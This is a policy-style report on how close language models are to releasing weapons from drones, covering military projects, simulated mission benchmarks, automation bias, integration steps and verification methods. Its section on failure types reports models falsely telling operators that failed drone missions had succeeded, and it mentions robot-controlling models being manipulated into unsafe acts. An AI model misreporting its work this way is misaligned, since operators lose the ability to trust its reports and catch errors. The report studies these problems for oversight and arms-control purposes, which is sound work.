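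Helsing's strike drones have gone to Ukraine, and the company works with Mistral on AI for defence platforms. In November 2026, Germany's military procurement office announced that two German one-way attack drones had passed live-fire trials, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026), an article about Helsing and its competitor Stark. These facts do not show that a European language model was already guiding attack drones, because no public evidence places a Mistral model on the drones that Germany tested or on those in Ukraine.

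### Chinese work with DeepSeek

There is more documentary evidence about China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, many of which refer to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its language models. The main cases rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Language model | Reported purpose |
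|---|---|---|---|
| P60 military vehicle from Norinco, a state arms company | Product unveiling, February 2025 | DeepSeek | Combat-support work at 50 km/h without a driver |
| PLA purchases | Procurement notices, 2025 | DeepSeek in a dozen, Alibaba's Qwen in one | Various military uses |
| Beihang University | Patent filing, 2025 | DeepSeek | Better decisions by drone swarms that target small, slow aircraft |
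| Xi'an Technological University | Research summary, May 2025 | DeepSeek | Assessment of 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds |

None of these accounts describes a weapon firing. Reuters could not confirm that all the products existed, and it cautioned that patents do not necessarily describe working technology. The P60 is the closest to a real machine, but its reported role is combat support, and "powered by DeepSeek" could mean that the model drives the vehicle or only that it answers the crew's questions. Procurement notices show what an army wants to buy, and they are good evidence of intent because a military usually plans to use what it pays for.

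The Beihang patent comes closest to weapon release because it covers a drone swarm that acts against other aircraft. Its purpose resembles that of the OpenAI and Anduril partnership, but in the patent the model would help direct the drones instead of briefing a person.

Reuters could not verify the Xi'an result, which the researchers compared with 48 hours of work by human planners. The claimed speed is about 208 scenarios a second. A language model would need a great deal of hardware to write even a short assessment of each scenario at that rate. The model probably sets up the problem and explains the outcome, while an ordinary simulation runs the scenarios and accounts for most of the speed.

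Chinese research on running DeepSeek near the front also calls for some skepticism. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, relays claims that the model suits drones, uncrewed boats and forward fire-control posts because it is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the fraction is an estimate, and one-eighth of a very large model can still be far too large for a small drone. Smaller versions would fit but would be less capable.

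The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also draws on procurement documents and concludes that the PLA is experimenting with language models for many tasks, including coordinating uncrewed vehicles. Two dozen of the tenders and patents that Reuters saw concern drones that recognise and follow targets or fly in formation. Image recognition and conventional control software can do those tasks, so these documents aren't evidence that the drones use language models. Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of weapons, but how the PLA's systems work and how widely it has deployed them are state secrets.

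### What is unknown about combat use

Scout AI's test is the strongest well-documented public case of a language model in a chain that ended in weapon release. It is the only one of these cases in which the public accounts identify the type of model, describe its part in the attack and report a real explosion. The evidence is weakest on what cleared the drone to detonate. "Computational clearance" means that software did, but that software could have been one of the language models or a fixed rule that ran once the drone had reached its target. If it was a fixed rule, a language model would have started and directed the attack without sending the final signal.

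No comparable account of combat use appears to be public. The technology's current limits give some reason to expect that language models rarely fly attack drones. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study from a research institute on AI governance, finds that general-purpose models still can't match human drone operators. Large models can make complex decisions, but they are too slow for many tasks in flight and have not yet proved reliable in changing conditions. Small models are faster but less capable. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Until then, a military that wants the better models has to run most of them off the drone, over a link that an enemy can jam.

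GovAI also expects militaries to field less dependable systems anyway, especially where no civilians or friendly troops are nearby. It warns that American forces may have to choose between weaker American models and Chinese open-weight ones if the leading American companies won't support running their models on the drones themselves. Scout AI's smaller models, with about 10 billion parameters, were already on board.

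A language model in a headquarters would be much harder for outsiders to detect than one on a drone. Engineers who recover a crashed drone can find an image-recognition model on its computer. But if a model in a data centre chose the drone's search area, or matched a commander's description to a target, the wreckage would contain no trace of it. Only the command-and-control software's logs would record what the model did, and those belong to the armed forces that used it.

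## How reliably do models carry out orders, and does human approval catch the errors?

Armed forces seldom publish how often their systems fail, so most figures on how well language models command drones come from university experiments with unarmed and usually simulated aircraft. Success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the task, the scaffolding and what the researchers count as success.

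### Success rates in simulated missions

Iannoli and colleagues gave six language models four missions, each with ten simulated drones in calm weather. Every model attempted every mission ten times, without human help during the flight. In two missions, the model had to spread out the drones so that their cameras covered a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres. It could call a planning tool to calculate where each drone should hover in one of these missions, but had to work out the positions itself in the other. The third mission required a star formation. In the fourth, the drones collected readings from four ground sensors, and the model had to water a field only if average humidity was at most 57% or the temperature was at least 30°C.

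| Model | Coverage with planning tool | Coverage without tool | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The sixth model, Qwen3 8B, is small enough to run on a laptop. It completed the formation task in 20% of runs and never completed the irrigation task or the unaided coverage task.

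GPT's results for the two coverage missions look contradictory because the missions were scored differently. With the tool, a run passed only if every drone reached its place, then landed and switched off its motors. Without it, a run passed if at least one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and none collided. GPT often got its drones to the right places but failed to land them safely. Grok covered the area in all ten runs with the tool but stopped too early in three of them.

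The irrigation results are more worrying because the rule was simple. GPT and DeepSeek each collected all the readings in nine of ten runs, but each made the right decision in only four. Random guessing would have done as well, since about half the runs called for water. GPT watered too often and DeepSeek too rarely.

These models date from 2025, and the best current ones are considerably stronger. With ten runs, a model that succeeds every time could still have a true success rate of only about 72%, at the 95% confidence level. The table is better evidence that performance varies widely between tasks than that one model beats another.

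Models usually carry out simple flights correctly. Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,037 trials, all but 27 of them simulated, and 914 passed, including trials in which the right outcome was not to fly. With the ArduPilot autopilot, eight of 11 models completed at least 90% of six ordinary tasks, such as flying to a point and back. The models did worse on longer missions. They flew to a hospital they had looked up and returned in 37 of 51 trials, and they supervised a survey lasting more than ten minutes to its end in only three of nine.

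*MultiUAV-Plat* (2026), a set of 1,500 simulated tasks for 3 to 30 drones, shows the same decline with complexity. The best combination, DeepSeek V4 Pro with custom scaffolding, passed 70.3% of the tasks overall. It passed 98% of those that needed only basic operations, but 54% of those that required several drones to coordinate. A weaker model, Doubao 2 Pro, improved from 30.6% to 57.9% when the researchers replaced generic scaffolding with their own. A year earlier, the best pairing of small open models in *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) had completed 40% of its missions, although those tasks were different.

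Delays depend mostly on where the model runs. In Ramos Silva and Burke's main trials, models in data centres typically took 0.6 to 3 seconds to choose each step, while models on a laptop took 15 to 35 seconds.

### What 11 failures in 255 missions mean

In October 2026 Sautenkov and colleagues reported one of the best results so far. After an operator typed one sentence, their simulated drones searched for an incident and found it in 244 of 255 missions (95.7%). The team used newer models than the Bologna group and had conventional software plan the routes.

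Eleven of the 255 missions failed, a rate of 4.3%, or about 43 per 1,000. A standard 95% interval for the underlying failure rate runs from about 2.4% to 7.6%, or 24 to 76 failures per 1,000 missions. The true uncertainty is wider, because the calculation treats the missions as independent, but 210 of them reused the same 30 maps, and a model that overlooks a house once may well overlook it again.

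The number of failures depends even more on the mix of missions. The system failed in seven of 210 searches for a burning house, in none of 30 searches for wildfires and oil spills, and in four of 15 searches for a vehicle collision. At that last rate, a thousand collision searches would produce about 270 failures, though with only 15 trials the figure could plausibly be from 110 to 520.

Every map in the experiment contained an incident, whereas many real patrols find nothing. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the system would report a fire where there is none. Even when there was a burning house to find, typically about a third of the pictures from the search were false alarms. At the usual 37 pictures a mission, someone would have to look through roughly 37,000 pictures in 1,000 missions.

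These results can't be used to forecast performance in combat. The simulated drones always knew where they were, always received their orders and faced no wind, obstacles or flat batteries. The incidents were images that the researchers had pasted into satellite maps, and none were deliberately hidden. An enemy can jam the radio link, feed the drones false satellite-navigation signals, cover a vehicle or put out a decoy. The statistical interval accounts for chance variation but not for an enemy trying to make the system fail. An enemy who discovers a decoy that works will use it again, so a system that fails in 4% of simulated searches could fail in nearly all real ones. The drones would also tend to fail together, since they share a model and often a radio link.

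### Kinds of error, and what ordinary software catches

Some errors occur before the language model receives any text. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) tested 10,000 spoken orders in synthetic voices with 11 accents, with and without background noise. A speech-recognition program transcribed each order. A small language model, told to allow for likely mishearings, then had to choose one of 13 actions and the drone or team to carry it out.

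The system got both right in 70% of the clean recordings and 63% of the noisy ones. It usually recognised the action but had trouble with numbers and colours, because "two" sounds like "too" and "red" like "read". In one case, it heard "show feed" as "Sophie". Without the instructions about mishearings, accuracy on the clean recordings fell to 51%. The researchers made the test harder by leaving the drone's name out of some orders and corrupting others, and some of the synthetic speech was difficult even for people to understand. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) reports about 98% accuracy for orders to a robot arm, but from only three speakers. Orders that a soldier shouts over an engine would probably sound more like the noisy recordings.

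Checking orders against a list of permitted names catches some of these errors. If there are five drones, software can reject an order for "drone six". It can't detect the error when the speaker said "drone two" and the transcript has "drone three", since both exist.

A model can choose the wrong command for an ambiguous order even when the transcript is perfect. Ameri and colleagues' model had difficulty distinguishing "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, from "suspend", which makes it hover. A person who shouts "stop what you are doing" could mean either. Because both commands are valid, a format check would not catch the wrong choice.

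Models also invent positions. Sautenkov and colleagues' software rejects an answer if several of the points marking buildings are evenly spaced in a straight line, because the model has probably made them up. But a single invented point beside a real road and inside the geofence would look like a real one.

Many failures on longer missions happen because the model loses context, the text of the exchange so far. In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, the starting point, the remaining legs and the condition for finishing were often recorded only there. In the most common failure, which occurred in 20 trials, the model treated "command accepted" as if it meant "drone arrived", sent the next command too early, and reported the trial as a success.

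In 62 of the 123 failed trials, the models told the operator that the mission had succeeded. The researchers' own server was partly to blame, because the models were repeating a false message from it in 30 of the 62. But one model declared its mission complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the claim with the position. Models did much better when the replies they received plainly showed an error. They made no false claims in the 18 failed trials of that kind, and with ArduPilot they still completed 46 of 67 ordinary missions in which the server had rejected a command or a command had failed.

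The hardest errors to catch are valid plans that the user didn't intend. In the irrigation test, the command to open the water was correctly formed whether or not the field needed it. Software could have caught the mistake if someone had programmed in the humidity rule, but then nobody would have needed a language model for the decision. Conventional checks work best for limits that people can write down beforehand, such as a maximum height, and it is much harder to write down what an officer meant by "the road near the village".

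A check also relies on accurate instruments. On one of Ramos Silva and Burke's real drones, the barometer, which measures height by air pressure, overheated and then cooled in the wind from the propellers. The autopilot misinterpreted the change in its reading as a climb and lowered the drone. Every altitude display held steady during the descent, so a model could have correctly reported the displayed height and still been wrong about the drone's actual height.

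Models that control robots can also be manipulated into unsafe acts.

### Does the person who approves an order notice the error?

Human approval can only catch errors that have already been made when the human checks. In Sautenkov and colleagues' system, the operator checks the map before take-off, which could have prevented at most the five failures in which no point lay near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the image model failed to report it. Even a perfect check would therefore have left about 24 failures per 1,000 missions. Real operators would leave more, because they don't know where the incident is and would have to notice that a point is missing.

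Automation bias usually takes one of two forms. One is overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of omission. The other is following the machine's wrong advice, an error of commission.

The best recent evidence on soldiers is more encouraging than warnings about automation bias suggest. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

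The cadets changed their answer 14% of the time and the public 23%. It mattered little to the cadets whether the adviser was a machine, but they switched nearly twice as often if told it had been thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, though they can't prove it. Skill may also explain part of the difference, since people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing.

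A less reassuring result comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which people trying to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, no participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several distrusted a computer's moral judgement. But people may not realise how much advice has influenced them, and a moral dilemma invites more thought than one of many routine requests to confirm a waypoint.

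Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. Overruling the machine more often therefore improves safety only if the human approver does it when the machine is wrong.

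Several findings suggest that routine approval will catch fewer errors over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator whose search system succeeds about 22 times for every failure could easily stop checking its output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned of "approval fatigue", in which people confirm requests without reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising also erodes the skills it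 requires. An officer who hasn't planned a search for a year may be slower to notice that a plan leaves out a cove.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI's mistakes if they must decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations help when the answer is much easier to check than to work out, but otherwise they can increase overreliance. The first finding suggests that, for a strike, the operator should mark the target on the picture before seeing the model's choice. That takes time, so a commander could reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse. Microsoft has similarly proposed sending only uncertain or high-impact actions to a person.

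### Workload and fluent reports

Supporters of plain-language control answer some of these worries well by pointing out that an operator who doesn't have to steer has more attention left for noticing mistakes. In *DiffusionCinema* (2026), ten people filmed the same manoeuvres with a drone, once by remote control and once by written instruction. They rated their workload at 58 out of 100 with the controller and 22 with the instruction. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports that its system cut mission time by 64% compared with writing code by hand. Few rescuers would write code in an emergency, so a comparison with an ordinary map interface would have been more useful. In the same experiments, a language model without the system's domain knowledge and structured reasoning succeeded only 11% of the time.

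As the Swarm Forge experiment showed, directing several vehicles at once doesn't require a language model. Oregon State University's *one person can supervise swarm 100 robots study finds* describes American field exercises in mock towns, where a trained commander supervised more than 100 robots by choosing prepared "plays" and making small adjustments. The commander's estimated workload often passed the threshold for overload, but they still completed the missions. Most of the reduction in workload came from giving one order to a whole group, which a commander can do as well with a button as with a sentence.

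In a test with 18 volunteers, *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) found that operators were under less pressure while a plan ran smoothly, and under more when it failed and they had to go back to the language model. Average workload over a whole mission can hide this increase, which comes when the operator's judgement matters most.

Larger fleets also increase the operator's workload. Pilots using the mixed-reality display in *FleetScape* (2026) reported an average workload of 4.2 with the smallest fleet and 6.3 with the largest, and felt less aware of what was happening with the largest. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and said which colour of drone had vanished. Accuracy fell when the swarm suddenly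 grew by eight or more. After it shrank by two, people still reported a higher workload than the smaller number would normally cause. The task is artificial, because software can count drones better than people can, but the result suggests that operators who lose aircraft one or two at a time may not feel the reduction in workload at once.

The objection to plain language is that it can reduce workload by hiding the evidence. An operator can see on a map that a drone is in the wrong place, but "all three drones have completed their search" reads the same whether it is true or false. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. The 62 false reports of success in Ramos Silva and Burke are the sort of message that an overloaded operator would be glad to accept.

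The evidence that people find it easier to give orders in words is fairly good, though it comes from small studies. It doesn't show that they should receive the results in words alone. An interface could accept a spoken order, then show the model's summary beside a map drawn from the autopilot's data. The operator would still save the effort of steering and could see when the summary was wrong.

### Readback

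Aviation has long guarded against misheard orders by having pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions while the controller listens for mistakes. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), which describes software for monitoring these exchanges, a controller told an aircraft to turn right to heading 330, but the pilot read back "turn right 30" and got the flight number wrong. The examples in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) show that a full readback of a turn contains the action, direction, heading and callsign. Leaving out a number is harmful, unlike adding a filler word such as "ehm".

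Reading commands back would also expose many of the errors in Ameri and colleagues' test. If an operator says "drone two, stop" and hears "drone three, abort mission and land", the wrong drone and the wrong action are both obvious. Ordinary software can compose the readback from the fields of the tool call that is about to run. If the language model writes the readback instead, what it says may differ slightly from the tool call.

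How much readback helps depends on how carefully the operator listens. Ameri and colleagues' system misunderstood about 30 of every 100 clean orders. If the operator caught nine out of ten mistakes, about three wrong orders would get through. A tired operator who caught only half would let about 15 through.

Ameri and colleagues point out that too many requests for confirmation make a system unusable. Their rules require confirmation for every critical order, such as abort, but for other orders only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This reduces interruptions, but a model that is confidently wrong about a routine order will carry it out without confirmation.

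Readback also ends before the drone moves, so it can't show that the aircraft never arrived or that the model stopped early. The operator needs a second check against the drone's actual position to catch those failures. The experiments on drone missions mostly measured the models alone, and those on automation bias mostly used other tasks, so it is still largely unknown how many of a model's errors a drone operator would catch. Sautenkov and colleagues, whose study had no human participants, plan to measure this in their next one.

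## How many integration steps separate a chatbot from weapon release?

If the operator misses an error, the harm it can do depends on what engineers and commanders have added around the model. Seven added functions are enough to describe the projects discussed earlier, and a developer can add them in almost any order.

### The seven steps

This report has already covered most of the steps in the table below. Target information identifies the object an order refers to, and can be a track, a position or a picture that matches a description. Authority to release is permission to use the effector, given either by a person at the time or by a rule that a person approved beforehand.

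| Step | Usual supplier | Civilian use | Do the language model's weights change? | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access to a model | AI company or cloud provider | Yes | No | A contract, but nothing if the user downloads an open-weight model |
| 2. Tool calls | Contractor or the user's own engineers | Yes | Usually not | Very little |
| 3. Connection to command software | Maker of that software, with contractors | Yes | No | Published interfaces, licences, contract notices |
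| 4. Vehicles that execute tasks | Drone makers | Yes | Only if the model itself steers | Flights and purchases |
| 5. Target information | Military sensors and analysts | Partly, since rescuers also have to locate things | Usually not, though developers often train separate image models | The sensors, but seldom the data |
| 6. Effector | Arms makers | Rarely | No | Munitions orders, live-fire tests |
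| 7. Authority to release | Commanders, under their state's rules | No | No | General policy, but seldom a single decision |

Military and civilian uses are hardest to tell apart at the third step. Anduril's Lattice can also serve power plants, wind farms, ports, and search and rescue, according to GovCon Wire. In December 2024, Anduril released a software development kit that let other firms build applications for the Lattice network without asking permission (Breaking Defense, 2024). Those firms still depend on Anduril, because under the kit's April 2025 licence Anduril alone decides what counts as compatible with Lattice and can stop offering the kit without notice. American export law may also limit who receives the kit.

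Connecting a one-way attack drone to command software adds three of the seven functions at once, because the drone is both vehicle and effector. AeroVironment (2026) reported linking its Switchblade 400 to the Army's counter-drone command system at an Army event in the spring of 2026, with no custom work on either side. The interfaces it submitted covered finding devices on the network, reading their status and directing their flight, none of which amounts to permission to attack.

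### Where four projects stop

A system can contain a weapon that its language model cannot reach. The next table therefore lists what the model's output could reach, or was meant to reach, in each project.

| Step | Civilian search drone | Anduril and OpenAI plan | OpenAI's reported role in the Orchestrator contest | Scout AI's demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Yes | Planned | Planned, with an open-weight model | Yes |
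| Tool calls | Yes | Unknown | Planned, from spoken orders | Yes |
| Command software | Yes | Implied, to read data | Planned, through a contractor | Yes |
| Vehicles | Yes | No known link | Planned for later phases, through other software | Yes |
| Target information | Yes, for a missing boat or person | Planned, for hostile drones | Unknown | Yes, for a truck |
| Effector | None | Present in Lattice, no known link to the model | Weapons integration excluded from OpenAI's role; indirect link unknown | Yes, an explosive charge |
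| Authority to release | None | With the operator | Targeting authority excluded; release procedure unknown | Commander approved the plan; final clearance unknown |
| Weights changed? | Not necessarily | Planned | Unknown | Yes, according to the company |
| Where the model's part stops | Finding the object | A written assessment, if anyone built it | A digital instruction | At or just before detonation |

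The civilian drone is further along the list of integration steps than the defence partnership. Its model sends commands to an aircraft to search for a missing boat, whereas the model in the Anduril and OpenAI plan would only have briefed an operator. Readers therefore can't infer how many steps a project has taken from its military purpose.

The contest column has to be read differently from the others because its limits apply only to OpenAI's part of the product. Most of the unknown entries concern tool calls, target information and the final clearance, the steps outsiders are least likely to see.

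### Why the count depends on the unit

The count of seven refers to functions. The number of software connections is different, and it has been falling. The Army's Alex Miller compared its older equipment to a home in which every appliance needs its own adapter. Linking every pair of 74 systems directly would take 2,701 links (74 × 73 ÷ 2), while connecting them all through one common interface takes 74. Real forces never need to link every pair, but the reduction is still large.

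Ramos Silva and Burke examined 22 earlier systems that joined language models to drones. They found that developers had written 12 of them for one particular model, and that only one used an open standard to connect the model. With a shared interface like theirs, once somebody has connected one chatbot to a drone, connecting a second takes almost no further integration steps.

Counting the organisations involved gives a different ranking. The bid led by Applied Intuition needed OpenAI, the contractor, the drone makers and the Pentagon. According to public accounts, Scout AI took a general-purpose model from another company and did much of the rest itself. Each extra organisation is another place where someone can refuse to continue, as Google did when it left the contest, so this count may be the most useful for anyone interested in restraint.

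Approvals are fewer. The accounts of Scout AI's test describe one, for the plan, while Anduril's demonstration in California would have taken three clicks.

The time required varies most. Anduril talks about connecting equipment in hours. Scout AI's founders started the company in 2024, blew up the truck by February 2026 and expected to need at least another year before deployment. Their system is therefore seven functions, one known approval or roughly two years of work away from a chatbot, depending on the measure. A claim that a model is "one step from a weapon" means little unless the speaker says what counts as a step.

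### Hours to join Lattice

Some people conclude that little work remains to connect a chatbot to weapon release. A civilian search drone already has the first four steps and a harmless version of the fifth, so a military only has to add the rest. Anduril's claims of quick integration are the best evidence for this view.

The best-known claim concerns Project Flytrap 5.0, a counter-drone exercise that the Army's V Corps led in Lithuania in spring 2026. *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*, a Columbus Free Press article hostile to Anduril, reports that firms new to Lattice connected their equipment during the exercise. Anduril said this took hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise have expected. More than 30 sensors and weapons joined the network, and the Army evaluated 12 of them.

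The Army's own account supports a weaker claim. In *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment*, Scher (2026) described evaluations of more than 20 systems but did not say how long the newcomers took to integrate. The two totals may be counts of different things. Scher also reported that the task force's common test standards were in use for the first time, which should eventually let others in government compare products.

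Anduril has made similar claims elsewhere, including about the Yuma trial described earlier. By the company's account, carried in UAS Vision's *Anduril’s Lattice Showcased in US Central Command’s Desert Guardian 1.0*, sensor teams at that exercise connected their own equipment from the documentation without direct help from Anduril, where earlier efforts had taken months. In Estonia the company connected two Estonian radars, a Ukrainian-developed network of microphones and a drone-tracking feed that American forces use, according to ASDNews' *Anduril Demos Connected Defense on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2025). All four accounts come from the seller, so they don't independently confirm one another. Robert Fletcher, a government employee at Yuma, did tell Vincent that Lattice was supposed to standardise the "plug-and-play aspect" of counter-drone equipment, but he was describing what he took to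 be the end goal.

The claim is still believable. Good documentation and a common interface do turn months of work into hours in ordinary software, and there is no obvious reason why a radar should be different. But the figure depends on when the timing starts. By the time a firm arrives in Lithuania with a finished radar and its own engineers, it has already done most of its work, and Anduril has already written the interface and the documentation.

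An Army event of the same month gives some idea of how much work that can be. At Operation Jailbreak, held at Fort Carson in Colorado, the Army wanted defence companies to open the interfaces of equipment that could not exchange data. The name does not refer to tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, the usual meaning of "jailbreak" in AI. According to the U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026), about 600 participants from the Army and more than 50 companies opened more than 74 military capabilities in around three weeks. If everyone had worked throughout, that would be about 24 person-weeks for each capability (600 × 3 ÷ 74). They surely didn't, and the figure leaves out preparation at home, so it is only a rough guide, but it is still far more than an afternoon's work.

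The published claims about integration taking hours all concern sensors and weapons joining Lattice, not language models. They still support the argument that few steps separate a chatbot from weapon release. If a model already has permission to send tasks through command software, it could reach every weapon that later joins the network without anyone changing the model. Whether it can use a weapon then depends on permissions inside the software. The engineers who connect a new interceptor may not know that a chatbot is on the same network.

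Columbus Free Press goes further and treats human approval in Lattice as close to a formality, because Anduril advertises speeds beyond human decision-making. That is a fair worry about where the product is going. But the article does not support this view of Flytrap, since it does not describe how the operators there approved their shots.

### Testing, communications and munitions

The opposing view is that the main difficulties lie outside the software connection. An armed force also has to test whether the combined system works, keep it working when the enemy interferes, certify that it is safe for its own troops and obtain munitions for it.

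The Defense Innovation Unit's Counter NEXT programme, which develops interceptors for shooting down drones, shows how long integration can take. The unit chose Anduril and Zone 5 from more than 65 applicants in autumn 2024, and both companies had finished initial flight tests by September 2025 (Maher, 2025, *Anduril and Zone 5 advance DIU counter-drone prototypes*). They still had to integrate the interceptors with the customer's combat systems and pass safety tests before a live-fire event planned for summer 2026, according to the Defense Innovation Unit. The first planned live-fire event was therefore well over a year and a half after selection, although one of the two companies advertises integration in hours. Much of that time must have gone into building new hardware, so the case overstates the delay for a weapon that already exists.

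Connecting a system also doesn't show that it works. Major Jared Whitaker, who leads technical integration for Flytrap, said that at Flytrap 5.0 "in some ways failure is still success", because companies could fix their products before soldiers had to rely on them (Elliott 2026, *Defeating the swarm*). V Corps doesn't plan to validate the capability fully until Flytrap 6.0, with a whole brigade and far more vehicles and decisions.

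Communications are a separate problem. The engineers at Fort Carson worked in a room with thick yellow cables hanging from the ceiling, which soldiers in the field don't have, and allied armies may not share a network. At Flytrap 4.5, Army teams were still working out how to move sensor data quickly, reliably and securely, and trying to close gaps that earlier exercises had exposed (U.S. Army's *Army enhances C-UAS data flow and interoperability during Project Flytrap 4.5*).

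For most people, munitions are the firmest barrier, since a wind-farm operator can't get a warhead from a software kit. For the American military, though, this step is also getting shorter. In June 2026 the Pentagon published a list of preferred munitions for one-way attack drones, with Northrop Grumman and several start-ups competing to supply cheap payloads that fit any drone design (Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*). As with a common software interface, the aim is to let a buyer change one part without redesigning the others.

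Some of the remaining distance was commercial rather than technical. DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026) reports that the Army's equipment had stayed disconnected since the Cold War because companies' single customer seldom insisted on open interfaces, and no company wanted to open its own first. In some command posts, soldiers gathered data by hand from eight or nine screens. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll then telephoned the heads of nine large companies within about 24 hours. Once each knew that the others would come, they sent engineers at their own expense and overcame the barrier in about a month.

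An army at war can also shorten testing and certification by accepting more risk. The Army planned rigorous tests of the newly opened systems at laboratories in Alabama and Maryland. But Breaking Defense's *Army sent jailbroken tech to Middle East as part of ongoing hackathon* (2026) reported that it had already sent some of them to the Middle East while the event was still running, because troops there faced Iranian attack drones. Driscoll wanted most of the updates to reach those troops within 30 days. How much testing the first systems had before they left is not public. The decision is easy to understand, since an untested connection may be better than none for a soldier under attack.

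Both views are therefore right, but about different groups. A company or hobbyist with a search drone and a chatbot has completed most of the steps but not the last two, which better software will not supply. A well-equipped armed force already has munitions, test ranges and commanders who can authorise an attack. It may need little more than a connection, some months of testing, which it can shorten, and a decision to go ahead.

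### What an inspector could find

This means that inspecting models would not be enough to verify an international agreement that bars language models from releasing weapons. Inspectors could study every weight and miss a violation, because a model that directs a search for a lost boat can have exactly the same weights as one that sends tasks to an armed drone. If the model is open-weight, they could download those weights without visiting the other country. Scout AI says it retrained its models, so comparing them with the originals would show a change, but not whether the drone carried an explosive charge.

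An inspector could learn more from the connectors. With access to the list of tools a model may call and its permissions, the inspector could check whether any of those tools led to an effector. Armed forces have begun to keep such documentation in one place for their own reasons. On 6 May 2026, the Army opened an online marketplace where companies publish and document their interfaces, although only vendors and officials can use it. Private companies may also hold useful records. Anduril's licence allows it to collect a unique identifier, a network address and details of which tools in its kit a developer uses and how. But a military network cut off from the internet might send Anduril nothing, and the company has no duty to a foreign inspector.

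Connectors also change quickly. If a new system can join Lattice in hours, as Anduril claims, an administrator can remove a weapon before an inspection and put it back the same evening, so a single inspection is weak evidence of what is usually connected.

Test ranges are harder to hide. Northern Command invited reporters to Falcon Peak, and the Army published photographs of a 30-millimetre gun firing at drone targets in Lithuania at night. Such pictures show vehicles and effectors but not what gave the orders. The captions in Elliott's article refer to "AI-enabled command and control", which could mean a chatbot, an image classifier or neither. An inspector with the right to attend a test could learn much more by asking to see the order that began an engagement and each step that followed it.

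Purchases also leave records. The counter-drone task force's order for Lattice is public, and trade outlets covered it, including Unmanned Airspace in *JIATF-401 USD87M contract is Anduril’s first task order under new enterprise agreement*. Such notices seldom name the model inside, if there is one, though the Chinese tenders that specified DeepSeek did. A military can also adopt a free open-weight model without a purchase order, and a country that keeps its military budget secret would reveal much less than one that publishes its contracts. An agreement that relied on purchase records would mostly provide information about countries that were already open.

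An inspector would do best to combine these traces, because neither a munitions order nor a tool list is enough to show that a language model has been connected to explosives. If a force had bought the munitions, connected them to software that a model could use and booked a range for live fire, the inspector would have reason to ask it for an explanation.

### Tamper-resistant engagement records

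Another approach, which Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013, is to check what happened in each attack. Their working paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, was written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Under their proposal, a state would record each engagement, including what the operator saw and what command they gave. The state would keep the record secret but run it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. It would then deposit the code with an international body. If somebody later questioned an attack, the body could ask for the record and compute the code again to check that the record was unaltered, since changing even one character would produce a different code.

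The attraction is that a state reveals nothing about its operations until there is a specific reason to ask. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's 2017 paper *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* makes a related proposal for robots in general, modelled on the aircraft flight recorder.

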